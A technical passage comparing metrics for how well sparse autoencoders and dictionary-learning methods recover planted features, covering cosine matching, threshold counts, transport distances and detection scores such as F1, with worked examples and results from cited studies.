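The first test used 16 planted features in 8 dimensions. Exactly three features fired on each of 50,000 samples, with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. The autoencoders had 16 latents. Over five training runs, TopK reached a mean matched cosine of 0.97 with the planted features, while a standard autoencoder with an L1 penalty ended at 0.63, down from 0.72 earlier in training. For both types, agreement between runs followed this score during training and ended near it.

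In 8 dimensions, however, 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so the raw scores greatly understate the gap between the two autoencoders. TopK, at 0.97, recovered nearly everything, while the standard autoencoder, at 0.63, scored close to random directions. If matches were all or nothing, the earlier correction for chance would put recovery at about 92% of the features for TopK and less than 10% for the standard autoencoder.

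The test also favored TopK by setting its k to the true number of firing features. The planted coefficients took both signs, and the proof assumes a TopK encoder that keeps the signs of its coefficients, which an ordinary autoencoder with nonnegative codes can't do. If the trained TopK autoencoder kept them too, part of its lead would come from that rather than from how it enforces sparsity.

Two further tests changed the size of the dictionary, with eight features firing per sample. TopK autoencoders had 160 latents for 80 planted features in the oversized test and 80 latents for 800 features in the undersized one. The next table compares all the results with estimates for random directions. The paper lists 20 dimensions for the undersized test, and the estimates for the oversized test assume the same number.

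| Test | Dimensions | Against planted features | Chance | Between runs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size, TopK | 8 | 0.97 | 0.6 | similar | 0.6 |
| Equal size, standard | 8 | 0.63 | 0.6 | similar | 0.6 |
| Oversized | 20 (assumed) | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Undersized | 20 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

For the oversized dictionaries, Song and colleagues explain the drop from 0.95 to 0.77 by ambiguity. With twice as many latents as features, each run learns several near-copies of a feature, and different runs learn different ones. Their plots support this, since many more than 80 latents were close to a planted feature. But the number of pairs averaged also contributes to the drop. The score against the planted features uses only the best 80 of the 160 latents, while the score between runs has to pair all 160. If 80 latents in each run matched at 0.95 and the other 80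 only at the chance level for their number, 0.53, the agreement would be 0.74. So 0.77 is compatible with two runs that both found every planted feature and differ mostly in their spare latents. MMCS with the planted features would be at least 0.95 in both.

The undersized result is much closer to failure than to moderate success. The 800 planted features are packed into 20 dimensions, so even a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.67 with its nearest feature. The score of 0.75 is not far above that, and the same crude correction puts recovery at about a quarter of what 80 latents could achieve. Chance also accounts for most of the gap between 0.75 and 0.60, because each latent has 800 candidate matches among the planted features but only 80 in another run. This difference alone shifts the chance level by 0.14.

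Song and colleagues attribute the low scores to insufficient capacity, but the data may also have too few dimensions for any method to recover the features. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, requires roughly K·ln(N/K) dimensions when K of N features fire, up to a constant factor. O'Neill and colleagues build on this condition in their analysis of sparse autoencoders. The formula gives about 5 dimensions for the equal-size test, which had 8, and about 37 for the undersized test, which had 20. An undersized dictionary in several hundred dimensions would better test the effect of limited capacity.

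A variation on the undersized test gives better evidence that the autoencoders had learned something. The researchers divided the 800 features into ten groups of 80, made some groups more frequent than others, and used the matching to count how many latents went to each group. The count grew roughly as the 1.34th power of the group's frequency, so a group twice as common got about 2.5 times as many latents. Random latents would have spread evenly over the groups. In a larger version, with 400,000 planted features and 1,000 latents, features that fired more often also agreed better between runs. The divisor makes a high score easiest to reach in that version, since a perfect score would have required recovering only one feature in 400.

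The 800 features were divided into groups, and only features from the same group fired together. When all the features were equally frequent, increasing the number of groups from one to a hundred raised agreement between runs from 0.62 to 0.67, but the score against the planted features stayed at about 0.74. Agreement can therefore rise without better recovery, so a small increase may not mean that the learned features are closer to the true ones.

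The paper's results on a language model are easier to interpret because chance agreement is much lower there. On Pythia-160M, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached an agreement of about 0.80 between runs, while random dictionaries would reach at most about 0.15. Agreement varied widely around that average. Matched pairs had a mean cosine of 0.51 in the rarest group of latents and 0.96 in the most frequent group.

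Song and colleagues also had a language model describe the latents in each pair and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.12 averaged 1.7. The pairs below 0.12 were further apart than a random direction typically is from its nearest neighbour in a dictionary of this size. They were paired because one-to-one matching assigns latents the remaining partners even when none are close.

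## Counting features above a cosine threshold

An experimenter often wants a count instead of an average: how many of the planted features did the method find? To get one, we choose a cutoff t and count a feature as recovered if some latent has a cosine above t with it. The thresholded recovery fraction is that count divided by the number of planted features:

recovery at t = (number of planted features with maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ) > t) / N.

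This form uses the largest entry in each row of the table of cosines, as MMCS does, so two features can share a latent. A stricter form first pairs features with latents one-to-one and counts a feature only if its cosine with its paired latent exceeds t. Both forms divide by N, so every missing feature lowers the score of a dictionary with too few latents, which is not the case for the mean matched cosine.

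The matched form can undercount recovered features because the Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total cosine, not the number of cosines above the threshold t. Suppose feature 1 has cosines of 0.95 and 0.81 with two latents, and feature 2 has cosines of 0.81 and 0.70 with the same two. The algorithm pairs them for a total of 0.95 + 0.70 rather than 0.81 + 0.81, so only one feature passes a threshold of 0.8 when both could have. Greedy pairing can also undercount. *On the Need for Metrics in Dictionary Learning Assessment* (Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif, 2014) gives an example with three features in which greedy pairing finds two and a better pairing finds all three. Replacing every cosine above t with 1 and every other cosine with 0 before running the Hungarian algorithm fixes the problem.

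We can also count the share of latents that lie close to some planted feature. Chevallier and colleagues credit a 2007 thesis by Sylvain Lesage with calling this share "precision" and the share of features that lie close to some latent "recall". These names can be confusing here, since precision and recall more often describe when a latent fires.

### The K-SVD test

Signal processing researchers counted recovered directions long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. The best-known test comes from *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006), which introduced the dictionary-learning algorithm of the same name. In each round, the algorithm finds a sparse code for every sample, then goes through the dictionary one column at a time, refitting each column and its coefficients to the samples that use it.

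The researchers planted 50 random directions in 20 dimensions and generated 1,500 samples, each a combination of three directions plus noise. For each planted direction f they found the closest learned direction d, and counted a success if

1 − |f · d| < 0.01,

which means an absolute cosine above 0.99. They repeated the test 50 times at each of four noise levels, for K-SVD and two older algorithms, and plotted how many of the 50 directions each algorithm found. In a smaller test, reported in *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, the same researchers planted 30 directions and combined seven of them in each sample. K-SVD recovered between 94% and 100% when the signal was at least 100 times as strong as the noise (20 decibels).

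Sadeghi, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2013), in *Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, ran nearly the same 50-direction test with the same success criterion. The table gives their results, averaged over 30 trials, for the method of optimal directions (MOD), one of the algorithms previously compared with K-SVD.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | 3 directions per sample | 4 per sample | 5 per sample |
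|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 85.4% | 77.3% | 7.7% |
| 20 dB | 91.5% | 91.8% | 87.9% |
| 30 dB | 88.9% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| 100 dB | 90.6% | 91.7% | 90.9% |

With five directions per sample, recovery fell from 88% to 8% when the noise became ten times as strong. A count can't show whether MOD lost most of the directions at the higher noise level or found them all with cosines of 0.98.

A cutoff as strict as 0.99 was reasonable in these tests because the dictionaries were small and the researchers gave the algorithms the exact number of directions in each sample. Researchers who test sparse autoencoders tend to use lower cutoffs, such as 0.8 or 0.9, which allow much looser matches.

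### What a cutoff guarantees

One purpose of a cutoff is to stop a merged latent from counting for two features. Suppose a latent d has a cosine of at least t with both f1 and f2, which have cosine m with each other. The two cosines add up to d · (f1 + f2), which cannot exceed the length of f1 + f2, or √(2 + 2m). Since they also add up to at least 2t,

t ≤ √((1 + m)/2), or equivalently m ≥ 2t² − 1.

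At a cutoff of 0.8, a latent can pass with two features only if the cosine between those features is at least 0.28. If the cutoff is applied to absolute cosines, the absolute value of the cosine between the features must be at least 0.28. A latent can pass with three features only if their average pairwise cosine is at least 0.46.

If the cutoff is high enough that no two planted features can share a latent, matching is unnecessary. Each feature that passes has its own latent, so counting the row maxima above the cutoff gives the correct number.

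A cutoff also limits how much of something else a latent can contain. A latent along f + b·g, with g perpendicular to f, has a cosine of 1/√(1 + b²) with f, so it reaches the cutoff t only if

b ≤ √(1/t² − 1).

| Cutoff | Two features can share a latent if their cosine is at least | Largest amount of a perpendicular feature, per unit of the main one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
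| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

A latent can pass a cutoff of 0.8 even if it contains three quarters as much of a second feature as of the first. Most people would call that a merged latent. Its cosine with the second feature is only 0.6, so the cutoff prevents it from being credited with both features, but it can still count as a match for the first.

Two dictionaries whose columns all match at a cosine of 0.95 can still differ greatly in how well they reconstruct activations. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with decoder columns that started in random directions and had to keep a minimum cosine similarity to them. With the columns frozen, the autoencoder explained 43% of the variance in the activations. Lowering the minimum to 0.95 raised this to 69%, and lowering it to 0.8 raised it to 79%, not far below the 85%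 of an unrestricted autoencoder.

Counting features above a threshold clearly improves on averaging because its chance level is lower. In the experiments with 100 or more dimensions described so far, a random direction practically never has a cosine of 0.8 with a planted feature, so a random dictionary scores zero, whereas its MMCS can be 0.35. Even in 8 dimensions, 16 random latents would recover only about 7% of the features at a cutoff of 0.8, while their MMCS is about 0.6.

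### The example dictionaries at two cutoffs

The two forms of the fraction agree on all five example dictionaries at a cutoff of 0.8, but differ on C at 0.7. The last two rows show dictionaries from earlier sections.

| Dictionary | Either form at 0.8 | Best cosine at 0.7 | Matched cosine at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (perfect) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (e1 three times) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (two merged latents, two unused) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
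| D (rotated pairs) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E (right directions, wrong firing) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e1, e1, e2, e3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| e1, e2, e5, e6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C and D recover every feature at a cutoff of 0.7 and none at 0.8, because their cosines of 0.707 lie between the two. At 0.7, C gets a full score even though it isolates no features, and matching halves that score. At 0.8, the dictionary of e1, e2, e5 and e6 scores higher than both C and D, while MMCS ranks it below them. The ranking at 0.8 suits anyone who wants to know how many features a researcher could read from single latents.

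### Three features out of 3,200

Korznikov and colleagues used a count of this kind to show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data fairly well and still miss nearly every feature. They built their data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each of which fired independently of the others, with a positive coefficient usually near 1. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, and JumpReLU autoencoders on it. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each latent fires only above its own learned threshold. All four autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

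In the first version of the test, every feature fired on 0.625% of samples. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of 3,200 features had a best cosine above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. These three methods still explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would accept as reasonable reconstruction.

TopK's result shows that the samples contained enough information to find the directions, so the other three autoencoders failed in training. The test was still near the limit of what can be recovered, since the rule of thumb from compressed sensing, K·ln(N/K), gives about 100 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200.

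It is less clear why TopK did better than BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. That is plausible, but the number of features in a sample varied, typically between about 15 and 25. BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to this variation, so one might have expected it to do better. They also warn against reading the result as a general advantage of TopK. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK autoencoders with frozen random parts stayed competitive with fully trained ones, as happened with the other architectures.

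With a cutoff of 0.8, one latent can count as recovering two features in this test. A latent halfway between two features reaches the cutoff with both if their cosine is at least 0.28. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each planted feature has a cosine above 0.28 with about seven others. Its cosine with the nearest is typically 0.35, and a latent halfway between those two has a cosine of 0.82 with each. In principle, about 1,600 halfway latents could bring almost every feature above the cutoff. BatchTopK's result is therefore stronger, because it recovered only 3 features under a generous rule. TopK's 99.9% is slightly less certain, although training is unlikely to merge features that fire independently. A cutoff of 0.9 would have practically ruled out double counting, since it requires a cosine of at least 0.62 between the two features, and almost no pair here is that close.

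### Frequent features and rare ones

In the second version of the test, some features fired far more often than others. Korznikov and colleagues drew the firing rates so that every tenfold range was equally likely, from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in a hundred. Each sample still had about 20 active features on average. All four autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

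The paper states a cutoff of 0.8 for BatchTopK's three features but does not repeat it for these percentages. The percentages can't be MMCS values, because random directions would already have an MMCS of 0.35.

Almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more features of middling frequency, but missed some of the most common ones. The distribution of firing rates lets us work out what this means for the data. If an autoencoder finds exactly the most frequent features, then:

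| Share of features found | Share of all firings they account for |
|---|---|
| 7% | 50% |
| 9% | 59% |
| 43% | 99% |

So a dictionary that lacks 91% of the features can still contain the ones responsible for more than half of all firings. This largely explains how the autoencoders could reconstruct so well. It also means that a dictionary that recovers 43% of the features can account for nearly all of a typical sample. Weighting each feature by how often it fires is suitable for summarizing ordinary activations. Looking for signs of rare but dangerous behaviour requires the unweighted fraction or, better, the fraction recovered among rare features alone.

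Splitting the count by frequency can also show what a new training method improves. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) adjust each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires at a chosen rate. They prove that a simplified version recovers all the planted features under conditions that include random Gaussian directions and roughly balanced feature frequencies. Their theory suggests that a feature with frequency f is most likely to be learned by latents whose target rate is between f and about √f. For a feature present in one sample in 10,000, that range is 0.01% to 1% of samples.

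To test the effect of unbalanced frequencies, they planted 384 features in 100 dimensions, with three firing per sample, and made half the features rarer than the rest. They trained autoencoders with 1,024 latents and reported a feature recovery rate for each half. When all latents had the same target rate, recovery of the rare half dropped sharply once those features fired less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. When they divided the latents into groups with different target rates, the autoencoder still recovered a good part of the rare half when those features fired less than 0.1 times as often as the common ones.

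In another test, the two halves differed in strength instead, with smaller coefficients for the weak features. Both versions found the strong features more reliably, and grouping did not clearly help. A single recovery rate for all 384 features would have obscured the difference between these two results.

### Arbitrary cutoffs and near misses

The cutoff is largely a convention, and results can depend heavily on it. At the most promising penalty in Plascencia's experiment, about half or more of the features would have passed a cutoff of 0.7, but only 9% passed at 0.9.

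A count also does not reflect progress below the cutoff. Chevallier and colleagues showed this by repeating the K-SVD set-up, with 50 directions in 20 dimensions, and tracking a dictionary over 25 rounds of the online dictionary learning algorithm. At a cutoff of 0.99, recovery stayed at zero in the first rounds, rose abruptly, and then fluctuated as directions moved above and below the cutoff. At the highest noise level, 10 decibels, recovery stayed at zero throughout.

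Sadeghi and colleagues had reported 85% for MOD with nearly the same generator, noise level and cutoff. The algorithms and number of rounds differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw only "85% recovered" and "0% recovered" wouldn't know that the second dictionary might have been close.

Results on the same benchmark can conflict too. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, this time reporting MMCS. TopK scored highest, with 0.644 at an L0 of 20 and 0.825 at an L0 of 100, and Matryoshka scored lowest, with 0.309 and 0.375. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka recovered the features best. The two papers cannot have used the same sizes, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 4,096 latents for 16,384 features could not reach an MMCS of 0.825, even if the latents blended features.

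The simplest way to avoid choosing a cutoff is to plot the recovery fraction at every cutoff from 0 to 1. MMCS is the area under this curve, as long as no best cosine is negative. With N features, a feature whose best cosine is 0.7 raises the curve by 1/N at every cutoff up to 0.7, so it adds 0.7/N to both the area and MMCS. At cutoffs below the chance level, the curve stays near 1 for any dictionary.

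The curve can distinguish dictionaries with the same MMCS, such as the two from earlier that both scored 0.9. For the dictionary with a best cosine of 0.9 for every feature, the curve stays at 1 until the threshold passes 0.9, then drops to zero. For the one that misses a tenth of the features and finds the rest exactly, the curve drops to 0.9 at the start and stays there.

When a paper reports only MMCS, we can still put a lower limit on the count. The recovered features contribute at most 1 each to the average and the others at most t, so for a recovered fraction R,

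MMCS ≤ R + (1 − R)·t, which gives R ≥ (MMCS − t)/(1 − t).

If the MMCS is 0.95, at least 75% of the features must have a maximum cosine similarity above 0.8, and at least 50% must be above 0.9. With an MMCS of 0.8, it is possible that no feature is above either cutoff.

### Distances between whole dictionaries

Chevallier and colleagues prefer to drop cutoffs and measure a distance between the two sets of directions. They start from the Euclidean distance between unit vectors, treating opposite directions as the same. This distance is 0.765 for directions 45 degrees apart and 1.414 for perpendicular ones. There are several ways to extend it to sets.

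The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any planted feature or latent to its nearest neighbour in the other set, so one bad latent is enough to make it large. An older proposal by Karl Skretting and Kjersti Engan averages the nearest-neighbour angles over all features and latents together, combining coverage and purity in one number.

Chevallier and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, which treats the comparison as a transport problem. The planted features hold equal shares of a total weight of 1, all of which must move to the latents, with each latent receiving an equal share. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible sum of each amount moved times the distance it travels. With as many latents as features, a one-to-one pairing achieves this minimum, so the result is similar to the mean matched cosine.

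When the numbers of features and latents differ, the Wasserstein distance penalizes extra copies. In B, the three copies of e1 receive half of the total weight, but e1 supplies only a quarter. The other quarter has to come from e2, e3 and e4, which adds 0.25 × 1.414 = 0.354 to the distance. Chevallier and colleagues note that the weights need not be equal and could reflect how often each direction occurs. The last column below weights features and latents this way, by their firings.

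| Dictionary | Hausdorff | Average angle | Wasserstein, equal shares | Wasserstein, weighted by firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (perfect) | 0 | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| A with two spares | 0 | 0° | 0.354 | 0 |
| B (e1 three times) | 0 | 0° | 0.354 | 0 |
| e1, e1, e2, e3 | 1.414 | 11° | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| C (two merged latents, two unused) | 1.414 | 56° | 1.090 | 0.765 |
| D (rotated pairs) | 0.765 | 45° | 0.765 | undefined |
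| E (right directions, wrong firing) | 0 | 0° | 0 | 0 |

When all features have equal weight, the Wasserstein distance is the same for harmless spares, copies that take turns firing, and a dictionary that lacks e4. Weighting features by how often they fire removes the penalty for the first two and keeps it for the third. That seems most sensible for someone who will group the copies before reading them, though the penalty for a missing feature is small if the feature is rare.

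The experimental evidence for the Wasserstein distance is weaker than the idea behind it. In the test with 50 directions, Chevallier and colleagues found that the distance varied less between runs than the average angle did, and that it did not depend on the noise level. They count both results in its favour. But if noise made the learned directions worse, a good distance should have increased with the noise.

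The reason may be the transport plan. The paper describes one in which all entries are equal, so that every feature spreads evenly over all the latents, instead of the plan that minimizes the total distance. Computed that way, the distance is 1.06 for the perfect dictionary A and 1.09 for D, so it hardly changes with recovery. If the experiments used this plan, they did not test the Wasserstein distance as the paper defines it.

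The same three researchers had also compared subspaces instead of single directions in *Metrics for Multivariate Dictionaries* (2013). Their data were recordings from several channels at once, such as electrical activity from different points on the scalp, and each dictionary entry was a matrix whose columns span a subspace. Comparing subspaces could help with dictionaries like D, where no single latent passes a cutoff of 0.8 but the distance between planes would be zero for each rotated pair.

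## Whether latents fire when they should: precision, recall and coefficient correlation

Dictionary E gets a perfect score from MMCS, one-to-one matching and every cutoff, but it is useless as a detector. Its latent along e1 fires when e2 is present. Since e1 and e2 are independent, e1 is present on only 10% of the samples where that latent fires, and the latent fires on only 10% of the samples where e1 is present. A latent that fired on a random tenth of the samples would do just as well. Direction scores don't measure when latents fire, so we have to run the autoencoder on samples and compare its codes with the planted coefficients.

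### Scoring a latent as a detector

Take one latent and the planted feature it should detect. Let TP be the number of samples on which both fire, FP the number on which only the latent fires, and FN the number on which only the feature fires. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP),

recall = TP / (TP + FN),

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It leaves out the samples on which neither the latent nor the feature fires, which are usually the great majority. If a feature fires on one sample in a thousand, a latent that never fires has 99.9% accuracy but an F1 of 0.

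These three scores treat firing as all or nothing. Coefficient correlation also uses the size of the coefficients. It is the Pearson correlation, over all samples, between the feature's coefficient c and the latent's coefficient z:

correlation = cov(c, z) / (sd(c) · sd(z)).

The table scores latents from the example dictionaries as detectors of e1. D is missing because its firing is undefined.

| Latent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Coefficient correlation |
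|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, latent along e1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, one copy of e1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| B, three copies added together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, (e1+e2)/√2 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| E, latent along e1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The blended latent in C fires whenever e1 or e2 is present, which is on 19% of samples. It never misses e1, but e1 is present on only 53% (0.1/0.19) of the samples where it fires. A copy of e1 in B fires only when e1 is present, but it misses two thirds of e1's occurrences.

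F1 ranks the blend above the copy, and not everyone would agree. Someone who reads a latent to learn what a sample contains may prefer the copy, because it never misleads. A variant called F_β lets the experimenter choose the balance:

F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall).

With β = 0.5, which favours precision, the copy scores 0.71 and the blend 0.58. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) recommend this setting for a method that uses several latents to detect one concept. The method picks the latent with the best F_β, removes the occurrences that latent detects, and looks for another to detect the rest. It stops when the group's F1 no longer improves. In B, where e1 is split across three latents, the group's F1 would rise from 0.5 with one copy to 0.8 with two and 1 with all three.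 Grouping does not help with merged features, as in C, because adding latents cannot remove a false alarm.

### What each score ignores

F1 ignores magnitude, and correlation ignores some faults in firing. To see how much this matters, suppose that a feature fires on 10% of samples with a coefficient drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and compare four imperfect latents:

| Latent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Coefficient correlation |
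|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every coefficient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fires at the right times with random coefficients between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Subtracts 0.2 from each coefficient and drops negative results | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Copies every coefficient, but also fires at 0.01 on all other samples | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The uniform shrinkage in the first row doesn't affect either score, although it makes the reconstruction too small. In the second row, the latent's coefficients contain no information about how strongly the feature fires, but the correlation is still 0.73. Most of the variation in a rare feature's coefficient comes from whether it is zero or nonzero, so the correlation depends mainly on whether the latent fires when the feature does.

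The last row shows a realistic failure. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that correlation cannot distinguish an autoencoder that fires the wrong ten latents from one that fires all hundred and relies on their magnitudes. In the paper's test with 100 planted features, ten of which fired on each sample, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders fired about 90% of their latents and had a precision of about 0.1. Latents chosen at random would have had the same precision, so a latent's firing was almost no evidence that its feature was present.

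### Where coefficient correlation comes from

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) used the score in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They mixed 20 artificial signals, tried to separate them, and reported the average correlation between the true signals and the estimates. Choi and colleagues credit the score to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who themselves trace it to the 2016 paper.

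Choi and colleagues also changed the score, matching latents to features by decoder direction and then computing the correlations of those pairs. E scores 0 this way, but it gets a perfect score under Barin-Pacela and colleagues' method, which matches latents to features by their coefficients.

### How to choose the pairs

The same choice affects precision, recall and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assign each latent to the planted feature with the highest absolute cosine, then average the scores over latents. Chanin later described the benchmark's F1 as using the "best-correlated" feature, which could mean the feature with the closest direction or the one with the most similar firing. E's F1 is 0.1 or 1, depending on which is meant.

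Pairing by firing also inflates the score, because it uses the same data to choose each pair and to score it. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 1,000 test samples, and each latent fires on 10 samples at random. A single latent has an expected F1 of 0.01, but the best of 4,096 almost always overlaps with the feature on at least two samples, for an F1 of 0.2 or more. Choosing the pairs on one set of samples and scoring them on another would remove this bias, though E would still get a perfect score.

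Klotz and colleagues ran into the problem with autoencoders trained on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. They had no planted features, so they used attributes that people had labelled in the images, such as a striped belly on a bird. In the simplest version of their method, they match each attribute to the latent with the highest F1. Larger dictionaries inflate this score by offering more candidates, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder.

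They also tested the pairs on images that differed in a single attribute, to see whether the chosen latents switched on or off with it. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes. A latent can have a high F1 because it detects something that usually accompanies the attribute, such as a background.

The choice of pairing may matter less when latents have consistent directions and firing patterns. Choi and colleagues compared training runs on CLIP, pairing latents once by decoder direction and once by how strongly they responded to each of 50,000 images. The coefficient correlation differed by about 0.02 or less for all seven methods, and their ranking stayed the same. The mean matched cosine changed more, falling from 0.27 to 0.19 for Matryoshka autoencoders when latents were paired by their responses to images.

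### When does a latent count as firing?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, like Klotz and colleagues, count a latent as firing whenever its coefficient is above zero. This works for TopK autoencoders, but it can fail badly for methods that find codes by gradual optimization. When O'Neill and colleagues applied one such method to GPT-2, none of the 16,896 coefficients was ever exactly zero, but on average only about 19 exceeded 0.00001. With a threshold of zero, every latent would count as firing on every sample, so its precision would equal its feature's firing rate.

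Raising the level removes false alarms but also misses weak firings, which are hard to distinguish from interference between overlapping features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that making firing strengths more variable lowered F1 for every type of autoencoder they tested. Researchers should set the level before comparing methods, or report results at several levels.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random sample containing the feature gets a higher coefficient than a random sample without it, with ties counting half. But AUC can be close to 1 even when precision is not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used their artificial samples to train logistic regression probes, which are linear detectors that learn from the correct answers. The probes had a mean AUC of 0.9999 and an accuracy of 0.9998, but a mean F1 of 0.974.

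### Averages and dead latents

Scores can be averaged over latents or over planted features. In B, the mean recall over latents is 0.67, because the three copies of e1 contribute half of the entries. The mean over planted features is 0.83 if each feature gets one latent, because e1 then counts only once. The next table shows F1 averaged over planted features, with each feature paired to a latent by direction and given 0 if it has none.

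| Dictionary | All latents | Latents that fire | Planted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (perfect) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A with two spares that never fire | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| B (e1 three times) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| C (two merged latents, two unused) | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| e1, e2 and two unused latents | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E (right directions, wrong firing) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The middle column is the most lenient. It gives a perfect score to a dictionary that lacks half of the features, for the same reason that the mean matched cosine can. Counting dead latents as 0 lowers that score to 0.5 but also penalizes the harmless spare latents in the second row. The last column avoids both problems, as long as e1 is not paired with one of its dead copies. The last column also allows two features to share a merged latent in C, which would score 0.34 if the pairs had to be one-to-one.

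Barin-Pacela and colleagues use a third kind of average. For each sample, they measure the share of firing latents that should be firing (precision) and the share of the planted features present that have a firing latent (recall). This gives common features more weight. Suppose a dictionary perfectly detects one feature that fires on 10% of samples and misses nine others that fire on 0.1% each. It detects 92% of all firings, but its recall averaged over features is only 10%.

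### Rare features are harder to detect precisely

How to interpret a score depends on how often the feature fires. The table shows scores for a latent that fires on every sample containing its feature and on 1% of the samples without it. The last column is for a latent that fires on every sample, and so gives no information about whether the feature is present.

| Firing rate of the feature | Precision | F1 | F1 of a latent that always fires |
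|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

The firing rates in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark span this whole range. An F1 of 0.57 is worthless for its most common features but would be very good for its rarest. Averaging F1 over all features hides this difference, so it helps to report F1 separately for common and rare features, alongside the score of a latent that always fires.

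*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses F1 to grade predictions of where latents fire in text, and adds a frequency-adjusted version because firing rates differ so much. In one of its models, the most frequent latent fired on over half of all tokens. Always predicting that this latent fires would give an F1 of at least 0.67 on an ordinary sample of text.

### Why the right directions can still give the wrong code

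The encoder in E is wrong, but even the best possible encoder of the usual kind can fail with a perfect decoder. O'Neill and colleagues proved this for autoencoders that compute their codes in one step, by multiplying the sample by a matrix and setting negative results to zero.

Suppose there are N planted features in n dimensions, with N larger than n, and any two features can fire together. Let G be the N × N table whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the input that latent i receives from one unit of feature j. A perfect encoder has to meet three conditions:

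- When feature i fires alone with coefficient 1, latent i must receive 1, so Gᵢᵢ = 1.
- When another feature j fires alone, latent i must stay silent, so Gᵢⱼ ≤ 0.
- When both fire with coefficient 1, latent i must still receive 1. It receives Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.

G must therefore have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which makes its N rows linearly independent. But every sample passes through a space of only n dimensions, so G can have at most n linearly independent rows. No encoder of this kind can meet all three conditions.

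An encoder can miss an active feature even when the sample has only one correct code. Suppose three unit vectors, f1, f2 and f3, lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, and at most two fire at once, with positive coefficients. Every sample lies along one of these directions or between two of them, so it has exactly one correct code, and a method that searches for the best code can find it. For the sample f1 + 3·f2, however, an encoder that takes the dot product with f1 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the latent for f1 does not fire even though f1 is active.

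Other encoder weights would fail on other samples, because the samples that contain f1 fill a 240-degree wedge and a latent with a linear encoder can only fire on one side of a straight line. MMCS is still 1, because the decoder in this example is perfect.

### How much the limit matters in practice

The theorem rules out a single-step encoder that recovers every possible code exactly, but it does not give the size of the errors. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that single-step encoders work with high probability on random codes if their weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem also does not cover encoders that refine the code over several steps.

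Barin-Pacela and colleagues quote a related bound for linear reading without the step that removes negative values. Ignoring constant factors, if 100 of a million features fire at once, a search for the sparsest code needs roughly 920 dimensions, while linear reading needs about 20,000. A typical language model layer has around 4,000 dimensions, which is between the two.

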